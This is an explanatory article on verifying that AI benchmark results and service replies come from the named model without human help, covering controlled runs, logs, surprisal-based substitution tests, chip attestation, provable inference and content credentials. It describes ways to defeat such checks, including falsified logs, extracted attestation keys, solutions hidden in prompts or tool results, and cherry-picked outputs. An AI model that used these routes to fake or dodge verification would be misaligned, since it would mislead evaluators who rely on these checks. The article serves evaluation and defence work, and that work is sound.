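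Another recent idea is for an agent's operator to sign each request with a cryptographic key. The signature shows which operator sent the request, but not whether an agent made it. Xu and colleagues note that a person, a script and an agent can all hold the same key.

Even a perfect entrance test covers only the moment of entry. Humanproof's pass lasts 24 hours, so someone could have an agent solve the puzzle and then type messages by hand for the rest of the day. On Moltbook, such a test would have kept out people who had no agent, but it wouldn't have stopped owners from telling their agents what to post.

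### Runs that the evaluator controls

An evaluator can prevent human help by running the system, which is easier than looking for signs of help afterwards. Kaggle, a website for data science contests, does this in its code competitions. Entrants submit a program instead of a set of answers, and Kaggle runs it on its own machines, usually with the internet switched off and a time limit of several hours. The tasks are ones the entrants have never seen, so nobody can answer them by hand. This method excludes the strongest commercial models because their owners don't release them.

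ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests those commercial models through their makers' public services. For ARC-AGI-2, it uses 120 "semi-private" tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk that these tasks will leak, because the organisation has sent them to outside companies. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep the tasks. It also gives the models no web search and publishes their answers and running times. Each score comes from a single run costing at most $10,000, so nobody can pick the best of several runs, but chance affects the score more.

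ARC Prize controls the questions and the interface but not what happens on the servers of the company being tested. If a puzzle takes a person five minutes, 120 puzzles take ten hours, so a few employees could in principle answer the whole test. ARC Prize makes that less likely by generally choosing services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, where its requests are mixed in with many others. This is a reason to trust the result, but it doesn't prove that a machine produced it.

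Outside developers must publish their code and submit it as a Kaggle program that runs within 12 hours without manual steps. ARC Prize's staff read the code, swap in unseen tasks and start the run. The program may use the internet and call commercial AI services, but the staff check that it doesn't contact any unknown service, because a person could be supplying the answers there. The contest for prize money has been stricter. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI*, its leaderboard runs had no internet connection, to keep the secret tasks from leaking. Cutting the connection also prevents a program from getting help from a person elsewhere.

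SWE-bench, the coding benchmark, relies more on records. Each entrant runs its own system on public problems, with one attempt at each, and submits the system's fixes and a log of the steps it took.

| | Who runs the system | Are the tasks secret? | Where a person could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle code competitions | Kaggle, usually with no internet | Yes | In writing the program beforehand |
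| ARC Prize's tests of commercial models | ARC Prize, through the company's service | Mostly | Behind the company's service |
| SWE-bench's leaderboard | The entrant | No | At any stage, if the entrant falsifies the log |

Entrants can also put human knowledge into the program itself. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that was already known, with the help of hand-built software around the model. Nobody intervened during the run, but the people who wrote that software deserve part of the credit. ARC Prize gives every model the same minimal interface in its main tests and separately reports runs that use a company's own memory features.

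### What reruns and logs reveal

Running a system again on new tasks is a simple way to expose edited results. The form-reading company reported 93.5% accuracy because people had read the least legible forms, but its machine alone would have scored 79.4%. An evaluator who ran the machine alone on 200 new forms would expect about 41 mistakes instead of 13, a difference much too large to be chance.

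Small amounts of help are harder to find. If people had read a random 5% of the forms, they would have raised the score by only 0.9 points, and the evaluator would need nearly 8,000 new forms to detect that reliably. ARC Prize looks for a similar discrepancy in submitted systems, and accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the results on public and unseen tasks are within three percentage points of each other. A larger gap could arise without any human help if the developer tuned the system to the public tasks.

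Reruns can't show what happened the first time, and for that the evaluator needs a log. A full log contains every prompt, every raw reply from the model, every use of a tool and the time of each. Human edits leave recognisable traces in it:

- A sentence appears in the final answer but not in any of the model's replies.
- A prompt contains a hint that neither the task nor the program supplied, like the suggestions OpenAI's staff gave their model during First Proof.
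- The numbering skips an attempt, or the system pauses for an hour between two steps that usually take seconds.

An evaluator can also detect a person posing as a machine from how the work was done, even when the answers don't reveal it. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people and AI agents on CAPTCHAs that involve clicking on parts of a picture. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable, but the order of their clicks reliably distinguished them. An evaluator could make the same comparison for a supposed agent that fills in web forms, just as typing patterns help to catch paid workers who use AI.

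A log that the evaluator records is much better evidence than one the entrant keeps, because a dishonest entrant can rewrite their own. If the model is openly available, the evaluator can also feed it the recorded prompts and check whether it gives the same replies. Small differences are normal because, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, rounding varies with the software and with how many requests the chip handles at once, and one changed word can alter everything after it. A paragraph that the model would almost never write is much more suspicious.

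### Which model wrote the text?

When the evaluator can see only a service's replies, statistics can help to show whether they came from the model the service names. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describes a test that needs 200 replies and a copy of the named model. The copy reads each reply and calculates how improbable the model would find each token, or fragment of a word. These values are called surprisals, and they give the reply a score:

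score = (total surprisal − total the model would expect) ÷ expected standard deviation.

An honest provider may run the model with more or less randomness than the evaluator expects, which shifts all the scores together. The test corrects for this shift, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the service if there are more of these than an honest provider would produce.

The researchers tried the test on 26 services that appeared honest, and it wrongly flagged them at most 6.9% of the time. They then simulated services that answered one request in ten with a different model. The test caught at least 69% of these in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, as served by its developer. Each test cost under $0.16 in requests and took at most about eight minutes on one GPU.

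That is an improvement, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an earlier test did no better than chance once 20% of the replies came from another model. The method suits customers of routing services, which pass requests on to whichever company is cheapest. It doesn't work for models such as Claude or GPT-6, because outsiders have no copy of these models to compare with.

The researchers also did not test it on human writing. The model would probably rate a person's own sentences as unlikely, but correcting one number in a reply, or picking the best of five replies, would barely change the scores.

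### Statements signed by a chip

Some processors support hardware attestation, in which the chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a hash of what it loaded there. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and the secret key used to sign it never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published program.

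*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to benchmarks. The developer encrypts its model and sends it to the protected area, and the evaluator does the same with the test program and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The chip then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, program and questions to the final score. If the program takes no outside input, nobody can edit the answers, but someone the evaluator trusts has to read the program to confirm that it takes none.

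The 2025 prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the same model on an unprotected GPU, and it was about 100 times slower.

GPUs with their own protected mode have since removed most of that slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that an H100 chip produced about 15% fewer tokens a second in protected mode with one model and 17% fewer with a larger one. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures.

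The bigger problem is that the signature may not be trustworthy. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted the secret signing keys by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. An attacker with those keys can run an AI model outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's checks.

The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a remote hacker lacks but a vendor with its own data centre has. An evaluator who doesn't trust the vendor should ask for the run to take place on an independent cloud provider's hardware.

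### Mathematical proofs that a model ran

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With each reply, the provider sends a proof that a model with those weights produced the reply.

Much of a language model's work consists of very long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a quick way to check such a sum without redoing it. Sumcheck breaks a sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) into 30 short rounds. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the provider has to give a consistent answer. A provider that started with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself.

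Checking a proof takes little compute, but producing one has been very slow. As late as November 2025, *DiFR* cited an estimate of 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a medium-sized model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems can prove a long stretch of text at once.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at several universities and companies. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a way to detect a provider or routing service that secretly substitutes another model. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one H100 chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second, and that checking a proof took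 about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for the same model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Other systems make different compromises. Sable is Solberg's system, and Song (2026) describes a third in *FlashProve-Next*:

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a proof | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds of GPU time in a test on a very small model |
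| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No | Designed to, but part of the security argument is unfinished |
| What it checks by default | One token per request | The whole reply | A random sample of the computation |
| Main gap | A reply cut short still passes | Unsuitable for private models | A provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply |

Solberg points out that, by default, FlashProve checks only the single token that follows the text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question if the model answers at once with a letter, but not for an essay. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve-Next can be made stricter, but lowering its limit from a half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

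A service with millions of users can't afford to multiply its computing bill by 70, but a benchmark is much smaller. At 110 tokens a second, proofs for 500 questions of 1,000 tokens each would take about 76 minutes on one chip. An evaluator could afford that, but not yet proofs for long tasks. FlashProve's tests used sequences of 1,024 tokens and Sable's used up to 16,384, while a coding agent may read millions.

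FlashProve's and Sable's proofs also cover a slightly altered model, because both systems replace the usual approximate arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that one Qwen model and its altered version ranked the same token first at only 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, the altered versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An evaluator should therefore report the altered model's score and not assume that it applies to the original.

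Someone also has to check the verification system itself. Anthropic's team proved the key security properties of FlashProve's design in Lean, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

### Signed credentials for images and video

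Images and video can carry a signed record of how they were made. Under the C2PA standard, which several camera makers and AI companies support, the camera or program that creates a file attaches this record and signs it along with a hash of the file. If someone alters the image or video without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. OpenAI and Google attach these records, called content credentials, to images that their models generate.

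Signing takes little effort, but a missing credential proves little. A screenshot doesn't carry the original's credential, and many websites remove credentials from uploaded pictures. A valid signature can also be misleading. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates after a user got a camera to sign an image it hadn't taken.

Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of a photography competition. If the rules had required a credential signed by an AI company, his photograph would have failed. But he could have uploaded it to an image generator and asked for an exact copy, which would have received a genuine credential.

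### What a person can do before and after the model runs

Astray's hypothetical trick works against every kind of proof described here. Someone can write a solution, paste it into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The proof would be valid because the model did produce that output from that input. With an AI agent, someone could instead disguise the solution as a web search result. Song says explicitly that FlashProve-Next doesn't check whether tool results are true.

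A person can also choose among a machine's outputs. If each attempt has its own proof, the vendor can submit a successful one and delete the others.

The evaluator can close both gaps for a single question by writing the whole prompt and supplying the random number that determines which words the model outputs. The prompt then can't contain a hidden solution. Sable allows the evaluator to supply the random number, and because its arithmetic is exact, each combination of prompt and random number has only one valid reply, so the vendor can't choose among several.

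An agent takes many steps, and the evaluator would have to check that the input to each step came only from earlier outputs and from tools the evaluator trusts. In practice, the evaluator would have to run the tools itself, as in a controlled run.

Commercial models add another difficulty, because their makers usually put hidden prompts before the user's question. FlashProve-Next has the provider commit to these prompts in advance, as it does with the weights. The evaluator still can't read them, but if it writes its questions after the commitment, the prompts can't contain the answers.
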